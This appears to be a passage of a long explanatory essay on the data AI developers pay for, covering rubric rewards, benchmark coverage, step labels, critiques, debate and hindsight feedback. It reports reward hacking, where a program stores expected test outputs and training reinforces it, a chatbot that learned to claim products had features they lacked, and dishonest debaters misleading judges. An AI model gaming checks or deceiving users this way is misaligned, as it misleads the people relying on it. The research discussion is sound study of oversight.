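Benchmarks indirectly show where developers can measure progress. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations, matches 29 benchmarks to American occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Ease of checking can't fully explain this pattern, because the benchmarks also cover 5 of 7 legal occupations, where many questions have no single right answer. Benchmark builders presumably also choose fields where the work is valuable.

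### Rubrics as a substitute for an answer key

A rubric breaks the question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that are easier to check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. Each question had its own list, with 7.5 criteria on average. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the judge. In the simplest version it decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

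*r* = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

With one criterion, "matches the answer key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In training, each criterion of these types has a weight of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the weights add up to 5.3.

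Suppose an answer correctly calculates 780 units and recommends giving all of them. The judge might accept the formula, the arithmetic and the use of the patient's data, and reject the rest. The reward would be (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5.3 ≈ 0.45, almost half marks for dangerous advice. GRPO compares answers within a group, so training would still discourage this answer if the others were safer, but would encourage it if they were worse.

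A second version avoids fixed weights by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. It did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

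| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a language model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a language model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model wrote from good reference answers. At an assumed $100 each, 3,500 physician rubrics would cost $350,000, while a language model could write as many for a tiny fraction of that. Experts are still needed, however, because someone has to supply the reference answers. Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers barely beat a judge that compared each answer with a reference.

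Imitating expert answers did worst, which suggests that expert knowledge is more useful as a standard for marking answers than as text to copy. I would be cautious about the size of the gap, because HealthBench itself marks answers with rubrics and the same model served as judge in training and testing. The team also works at Scale AI, which sells training data. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't rely on a judge's opinion, the relative gain over scoring without a rubric was 7%.

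Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. A 2026 survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cites work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

### What developers now pay for

Checking an answer costs almost nothing, but writing a good problem and a working check can be expensive. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two-thirds of revenue goes to the contractors.

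That 91% is about $560 million in six months, or 400 times what Llama 2's comparisons would have cost at a dollar each. The money comes from many customers, and some of it pays for testing models rather than training them. But Mercor is only one vendor. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes has reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though nobody gives a separate figure for training environments.

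A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, where a model practises a task and software checks the result. Mercor's chief executive reports that in 2026 the company bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for such environments (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation of October 2025.

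Individual prices are also high. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that a record of one user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500). The same article describes demand moving from labels to tasks, environments and the programs that check them.

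This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply use the cheapest data. 硅星人 reports that buyers have begun to calculate the return on each purchase and to train models with and without the data, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be bad. This suggests they are at least trying to choose on merit. A more careful version of the cost explanation still holds, because a task with an automatic check can be reused. If a $1,500 task is used to score 10,000 attempts, each score costs 15 cents, well below the price of a human comparison.

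The data developers buy also depends on what they can sell. Foody writes that laboratories "want models that do economically valuable work", and a lawyer's rubric for a contract fits that aim. Evidence on whether a chatbot's advice left someone better off a year later may cost no more to collect, but it is less obvious who would pay for it.

### When the check is wrong

Expensive tasks can still have bad checks. According to 硅星人, OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and a review of 138 of the benchmark's problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. The rate in the rest of the benchmark may differ. People had already screened this benchmark for quality, so training sets put together faster probably have such faults too.

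Besides adding noise to training, a faulty check can reward wrong solutions and penalize correct ones. Suppose a model writes four programs for a task whose tests cover only five known inputs. One program stores the five expected outputs without solving the task. Another solves the task but fails because the tests require a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The other two are wrong and fail. Only the first program passes, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and gives the correct program −0.58, the same as the other two.

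Training is more likely to reinforce shortcuts when problems are hard. If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts and passes the tests with a shortcut in another 5%, five out of six rewards go to the shortcut. Training makes the shortcut more common, and running more attempts doesn't prevent this. When the answer is a number, automatic checks are harder to exploit than reward models, but software tests only partly describe what the developer wanted.

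DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate test inputs for 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. It then discarded tests that gave the wrong result for correct human solutions and kept those that caught incorrect ones. This worked because contest sites hold many solutions already marked right or wrong. Few other kinds of work have such a record, so developers who want equally reliable checks for them probably have to pay people to build and test those checks.

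Even when a check is sound, optimizing too hard for it can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Tulu 3*, some runs of the small model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, nearly two points above the version Ai2 released, but tended to do worse on other tests. Letting the model drift further from its starting point usually lowered its average score. A check on the final answer also gives the same reward to a correct solution as to a lucky guess or a solution with two errors that cancel out.

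## Step labels, written critiques and debate

People who know a subject well can mark each step of a model's reasoning, write down what is wrong with an answer, or judge a debate between two models. All three methods require more from people than picking the better of two answers, and none has replaced such comparisons as the standard. Researchers later found ways to have software do much of the human work in each method. If cost was what held these methods back, they should have spread once that happened. They should also have worked well for the few teams that paid for the human data.

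### Marking each step of a solution

Process supervision labels each step of the reasoning as right or wrong, so a lucky guess no longer scores as high as a sound solution. A reward model trained on these labels scores every step. Developers can use the scores in reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem.

A step label carries more information than a check on the final answer. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be in any of the ten steps, or there may be none, so locating it yields up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, while checking the answer yields at most one. But checking the answer is free, and finding the mistake takes a person who can follow the mathematics.

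In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of label on the school math problems in GSM8K. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a four-question test for the job, and the team later discarded the work of four of the 21. This left 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

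The team measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a right answer rested on faulty reasoning:

| Method | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on answer checks | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

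The step labels helped very little here. The difference between the last two rows is about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance, and the figures for faulty reasoning are even less certain because the raters often disagreed. One reason is that the reward model trained on answer checks had learned to judge steps anyway. Its outputs matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning more often leads to a result that people like.

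Reinforcement learning on final answers alone left much more faulty reasoning. One solution reached the right number of face masks using the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". Such errors would matter to a tutoring service but might not matter to a developer who only needs the number.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tried again with a stronger model, harder problems, from the MATH benchmark, and about 80 times as many labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid wasting annotators' time on obvious errors, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly. In a simulation, randomly chosen solutions required about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same performance.

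The reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, and if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The team solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems by using these scores to choose among many candidate solutions. A reward model trained on answer checks did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent exams, the step-trained model reached 72.9%, the answer-trained model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

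The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled test with smaller models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large reward model as the annotator. Step labels gave better results than answer labels at every dataset size. The results also suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many answer labels, which would reconcile this study with Uesato's. Step labels therefore seem to have a real advantage, at least in mathematics, but only when a developer has many of them.

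OpenAI did not publish what the step labels cost. Annotators labeled 101,599 solutions before filtering. If each solution took five minutes and labor cost $40 an hour, the labels would have cost about $340,000, or a quarter of what Llama 2's comparisons would have cost at a dollar each. That amount would be easily affordable for a large company but not for a university laboratory.

### Step labels without annotators

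In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels that anyone could train on for free. But the labels mark mistakes made by a version of GPT-4, and other models make different ones.

Later that year, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels using only an answer key. A language model completes a partial solution several times. If any completion reaches the right answer, the last step of the partial solution counts as good.

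On 160 steps that the researchers checked by hand, these labels were 86% accurate with four attempts per step, and more attempts made them less accurate. If the model still reaches the right answer one time in ten after a mistaken step, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and the step is wrongly labeled good, is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. With eight attempts it is 57%.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. On MATH, the resulting reward model chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The researchers attribute this to the size of their dataset and to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models they tested, so the result does not show that the automatic labels were more accurate than human ones. In reinforcement learning, the step rewards raised a small model, Mistral 7B, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while a reward model trained on answer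 checks raised it to 31.3%. After that training, choosing MATH solutions with the step-trained reward model was less accurate than taking the most common answer (41.1% against 42.3%), apparently because Mistral 7B had improved too much for the reward model to judge its solutions well.

Several DeepSeek researchers co-wrote *Math-Shepherd*, so the company knew how to make cheap step labels more than a year before it released R1. It still gave R1-Zero no step rewards, having decided against reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and computing costs. This is strong evidence that the price of annotation did not keep step labels out of R1-Zero.

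Research on step rewards has continued, mostly with automatic labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes labels from Z3 and Isabelle, programs that check logic and proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a reward model for proofs written in ordinary language.

The labels are less dependable where no such checker exists. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels each step in writing a software test by completing the test from that step many times, much as *Math-Shepherd* does, and human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information before answering, a language model writes the labels. The researchers agreed with 84% of them in a sample of 50 attempts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is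 perfect, the labels' agreement with those of a stronger model was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. This is a serious weakness, because reasoning is where step labels are supposed to add something that an answer check can't.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to using reward models to judge steps, because they can be gamed like any other reward model. Developers had adopted automatic answer checks partly to escape that problem. The paper proposes checking steps with a program instead. Meanwhile, detailed feedback has returned to training through on-policy distillation, in which specialist models rate every token without anyone deciding whether a step is correct.

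### Learning from written critiques

For a written critique, one unit of data is a comment on one output, such as "the summary leaves out why she moved". In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), one annotator for each of 5,000 Reddit posts chose the better of two summaries, described the most important flaw in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. This allows an unusually direct comparison between critiques and the other two kinds of data. The data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000, so the three labels for a post cost at most $8.

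To learn from a critique, a language model reads the flawed summary and the comment and writes five revisions. It then picks the revision that seems to deal with the comment best, and the researchers train GPT-3 to write summaries like the chosen ones. They measured how often people preferred the results to the annotators' own summaries:

| What the model learned from | Preferred to annotators' summaries |
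|---|---|
| Unrevised model summaries | 27.3% |
| Annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9% |
| Revisions based on critiques | 31.3% |
| Revisions, then the best of 64 attempts according to comparisons | 50.8% |

The standard errors on the first three figures are about 1.7 points, so critiques' lead over ideal summaries could be due to chance. A reward model trained only on the comparisons beat all three when it chose the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. That isn't quite a fair test, since the others had only one attempt. The last row came from a separate evaluation, but it suggests that a model learns different things from critiques and comparisons.

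The critiques may have contributed less than the revising did. When the model revised its summaries without a critique, people preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. With a critique, and no selection among revisions, they preferred it 63.9% of the time. About two-thirds of the improvement over 50% therefore came without any human help. The critiques did help the model fix the most important flaw, which it did 49.6% of the time with a critique and 30.8% without one.

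Earlier models would have made little use of written critiques, however cheap the critiques were. Scheurer and colleagues asked models of different sizes to remove particular words from a sentence. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time. A version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time, and the smallest almost never did.

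Once models could follow critiques, they could also write them. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used model-written critiques, which removed the cost of collecting them from people. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) trained small, cheap models to give feedback on an agent's actions, and on three benchmarks the agents did better than ones that had only imitated demonstrations. Of the three methods, critiques probably fit the cost explanation best, because developers used them soon after models could write them.

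A model that can write a good critique may also be able to improve its answer without one, so critiques become less necessary as they become cheaper. Developers also didn't always use critiques when they were free. UltraFeedback included one for every answer, but developers who prepared the dataset for DPO usually threw them away.

### Debate as a way to judge experts

Step labels and critiques both depend on a person who can spot the error. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions where that is too hard. Two models give answers and take turns arguing, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each model learns to win, and each debate produces one unit of data, the person's verdict.

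Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or know how to solve it. The method relies on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested for each setting.

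A mathematical version shows how much a weak judge could do if the claim held. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576 and its opponent says the count is wrong. The first model must then give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first model splits that half again, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge has to check a few additions and whether that number is prime, but doesn't have to count the primes.

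If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and human judges are not algorithms.

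"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed limiting the cost of human judges as RLHF does, by having people judge a sample of debates and training a reward model to predict their verdicts. The bigger obstacle at the time was that language models could not hold a sensible argument, so the paper tested debate on images instead. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels.

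### Debates with human judges

In early tests by Parrish and colleagues (2022), people argued for one or two turns about the answers to reading questions, and judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let debates run longer and let judges see the story only through quotations that the software had verified. Its baseline was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

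The study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. It had 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and produced 413 sessions. A company that wanted tens of thousands of verdicts could hardly have collected them this way. Using models as debaters would have made collection easier, but debate no longer helped when GPT-4 argued in place of people. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much evidence as people did. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants also fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

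A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and the software used the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
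| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A verdict that is right 88% of the time carries about 0.47 bits, compared with 0.24 bits at 78% and 0.03 bits at 60%. Debate therefore made a non-expert's label far more informative. Judges gave 6,476 verdicts in a little over 1,000 hours, or about nine minutes each. At the $20 hourly wage assumed earlier for annotators, a verdict would cost roughly $3, less than twice the estimated cost of comparing two long chatbot answers. By 2024, the cost of judges alone could no longer explain why large companies trained on comparisons instead of debates.

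Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive models made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where better arguments mainly helped the side that was wrong. Michael and colleagues liken RLHF to consultancy because a person judges a single expert with nobody to contradict it. If the result holds more widely, debate should become more useful as models improve, while ordinary feedback becomes riskier.

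Selecting persuasive arguments differs from training a model to debate. Khan and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 made it a better debater but not as good as Claude 2.0. They also cite work at Anthropic by Ansh Radhakrishnan, who trained debaters with reinforcement learning in 2023, using single-turn debates and no human judges.

### What else stands in the way of debate

Much of the success in these experiments depended on verified quotations. Without them, language-model judges became less accurate, because a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. No comparable short text settles whether someone should see a doctor about a headache. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story, whereas a future model might also reason in ways that its judges cannot follow.

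Several studies bear on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims without an opponent. People who were unsure found true and false claims equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive overall.

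Adding an opposing debater seems to help judges even when they start with firm views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but people with mainstream beliefs benefited more.

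Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder problem in experiments at OpenAI in 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small pieces, and although both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, neither could say which piece contained the mistake. The judge could not tell this argument from a long but sound one. Buying more verdicts would not solve the problem, because the judges would be guessing. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in debates about short stories. Theorists are still working on rules that would prevent it, and research on debate now has some government support. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

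## Considered values, later outcomes and models of the user

People can judge a short debate or mark a step of reasoning in a few minutes, but other evidence about what they want takes longer to collect. They may need time to think about their values or to find out how a piece of advice worked, and an assistant may have to watch someone work before it can tell what they are trying to do. Researchers have built methods on each of these kinds of evidence, but none has become standard. They spent little on human data for these methods, so the price of labels explains less of why none caught on than one might expect.

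### Asking a wider range of people

At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of the UK and the US. Participants first described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The dataset holds 68,371 scored answers, each linked to its rater's profile.

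The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a random group choose one model for everybody. The smaller the group, the more likely it was to choose a model that other people rated poorly. Compared with representative groups of 100 Americans, groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the US sample as a whole better but non-white Americans worse.

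When Americans compared even the most popular model with three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time, where chance would be 25%. A developer that offers everyone the same model would therefore disappoint many people, no matter how many labels it bought. Profiles like those in PRISM are most useful for adapting a model to each user, but the usual RLHF pipeline fits a single reward model to everyone's choices.

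The participants' written descriptions show disagreements that can't be seen in their scores. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted all 1,500 descriptions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the chatbot to share unpopular views. They disagreed outright about safety restrictions and about how human a chatbot should seem. Many also distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which can't be recorded as a choice between two answers.

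These percentages probably understate how much people agree. The answers averaged 40 words, and people leave out things they take for granted. On PRISM's separate rating scales, average support for qualities such as factual accuracy was between 86 and 89 out of 100. Free text is also hard to label consistently. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

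Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that chatbots still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want. That seems doubtful, because developers can know that users want accurate answers and still lack a reliable way to train for them.

### Writing rules with the public

In Constitutional AI, a language model applies a short list of principles to many answers, so the method needs little human input. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write that list. The team, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after voting on 30. Each data point was a vote to agree, disagree or pass, and the team collected 38,252 votes.

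After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the team had 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and gave each statement a score for consensus:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement supported by 90% of group A and 50% of group B would score 0.45. A statement with 75% support in both groups would score 0.56, although overall support for the two would be almost the same because group A was nearly twice as large. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution had a score of 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if support is equal in both.

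*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the experiment but points out that it is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form a group. A statement that 10% of each group objects to still scores 0.81 and passes easily.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models did almost equally well on mathematics and language tasks, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was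 also more willing to answer some contentious questions. For example, it explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

Raters saw a small difference in harmlessness of 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels the score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better. Huang and colleagues also had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles, and they let the model decide what to do when principles conflict.

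### Asking which values are wiser

Principles that win broad support are often vague. For example, one principle in the public constitution is that the model should prefer the response with the most good qualities, which is little help in deciding what to tell someone about a headache. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect more specific guidance from 500 Americans.

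Each participant chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about how a chatbot should respond. If they began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It condensed the answers into a "values card". Following a card, the chatbot might look for people with more life experience who could help the girl, or for steps that would let her make her own decision.

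Participants next read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each unit of data was a judgement about whether one value was wiser than another in a particular situation. When most people agreed that it was, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages. If people judge value B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, the support for B also counts towards C. The method is meant to give expertise more weight without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. The value that women with experience of the abortion question mentioned most often rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. The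 result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value was placed fairly. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling, a risk Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. The study did not train a model on the graph, so it cannot show whether the extra detail improves a chatbot's answers.

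The cost of participants' time is easy to estimate for all three projects. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour. The estimates for the other two assume $15 an hour, and the one for the public constitution also assumes 20 minutes per person.

| Project | People | Time per person | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 70 minutes on average | £15,750 (about $20,000) |
| Public constitution | 1,002 | 20 minutes (assumed) | About $5,000 |
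| Moral graph | 500 | 15 minutes (median) | About $1,900 |

The total is about $27,000, or 2% of what Llama 2's comparisons would have cost at a dollar each. The interviews for the moral graph also used about 35,000 tokens per person, which adds only $525 in total even at $30 per million tokens. Recruitment fees and the researchers' own work would raise these figures considerably, and Klingefjord and colleagues say cost kept them from going beyond the United States. Still, a company that trains large models could easily afford any of these projects.

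The public constitution also fitted into an existing training pipeline, so technical difficulty was not a serious obstacle. Yet in 2026 Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt to make Constitutional AI more participatory, probably because a developer gains little from it on the usual tests and gives up some control over how its product behaves. The moral graph faced a more practical problem, because a developer would first have to build a system that recognises the situation in a conversation and looks up the right value.

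### When people change their answers

Most of these methods collect a person's view once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how well one answer represents what someone thinks. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order.

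The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. About 1,400 people started the study, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the true rates could be higher.

A developer learns less from each label when people answer inconsistently. Suppose either kidney patient is equally likely to be a person's usual choice. One label then provides about 0.67 bits of information about that usual choice if the person departs from it 6% of the time, and 0.28 bits if they depart from it 20% of the time. Two annotators who hold the same view but are each inconsistent 20% of the time will agree on 68% of comparisons. Annotators for InstructGPT agreed 73% of the time, so some of their disagreement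 may have come from individual inconsistency rather than different values, although choosing between kidney patients is harder than most annotation work.

Asking each person the same question several times would help a developer notice when people change their minds. But, as with the labels that Stiennon and colleagues bought for summaries, the same money buys more information when it pays for new comparisons, so a developer with a fixed budget has a good reason to ask only once.

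Repeating a question also doesn't show a developer which answer to use. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time, and others seemed to vary at random. Someone who considers fewer factors may have worked out what matters, or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that training should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that choices alone do not reveal which has occurred. Interviews might reveal this, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that the questions can affect what people come to want.

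### Judging advice after the outcome

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache can say at once whether the answer was reassuring, but not whether it was right. If training rewards immediate judgements, a chatbot can score well by making people too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed that evaluators still make comparisons, but in hindsight, after seeing what happened next.

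Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting people act on bad advice would raise ethical problems. In their main test, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the details of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer. It decides what to buy, is told whether the product has the feature, and then compares two chatbots' service.

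The researchers could also calculate how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $400 scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate judgements, its satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' real results fell below zero. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight judgements improved both. The team then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who gave one rating before they learned whether the product was suitable and another afterwards:

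| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no reason to prefer the hindsight method. Both sets of training labels came from a language model and cost roughly the same, so the difference in results comes from the timing of the judgement. This is good evidence that immediate feedback can be worse for reasons other than price, at least where a chatbot has information that the user can't check. The shopping test was designed to create that situation, and the participants were not spending their own money.

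The method can work even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. An evaluator who has to guess the outcome relies partly on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise its score by misleading them. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so although its errors still produce bad labels, the chatbot can't cause those errors by exaggerating.

The labels were cheap. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons, including 1,000 for validation. At half a cent per call to a language model, these would cost $55 if each needed one call and $550 if each needed ten. Simulating the outcome is harder. In the shop, a table listed which televisions had 8K resolution, so the simulation was little more than an automatic check. No such table lists what caused a person's headache, so a simulator would need estimates of how often each illness causes these symptoms and how people respond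 to advice. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

A developer with many users could collect real outcomes by asking people a few weeks later whether the chatbot's advice had helped. If one in twenty replied, getting 10,000 replies would take 200,000 messages, which is feasible for a popular chatbot. But the replies would arrive late, and people often can't tell whether the advice caused an improvement, such as a headache going away. A single response usually affects broader outcomes such as well-being too little to measure, as with single posts on social platforms.

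### Learning from everything a person does

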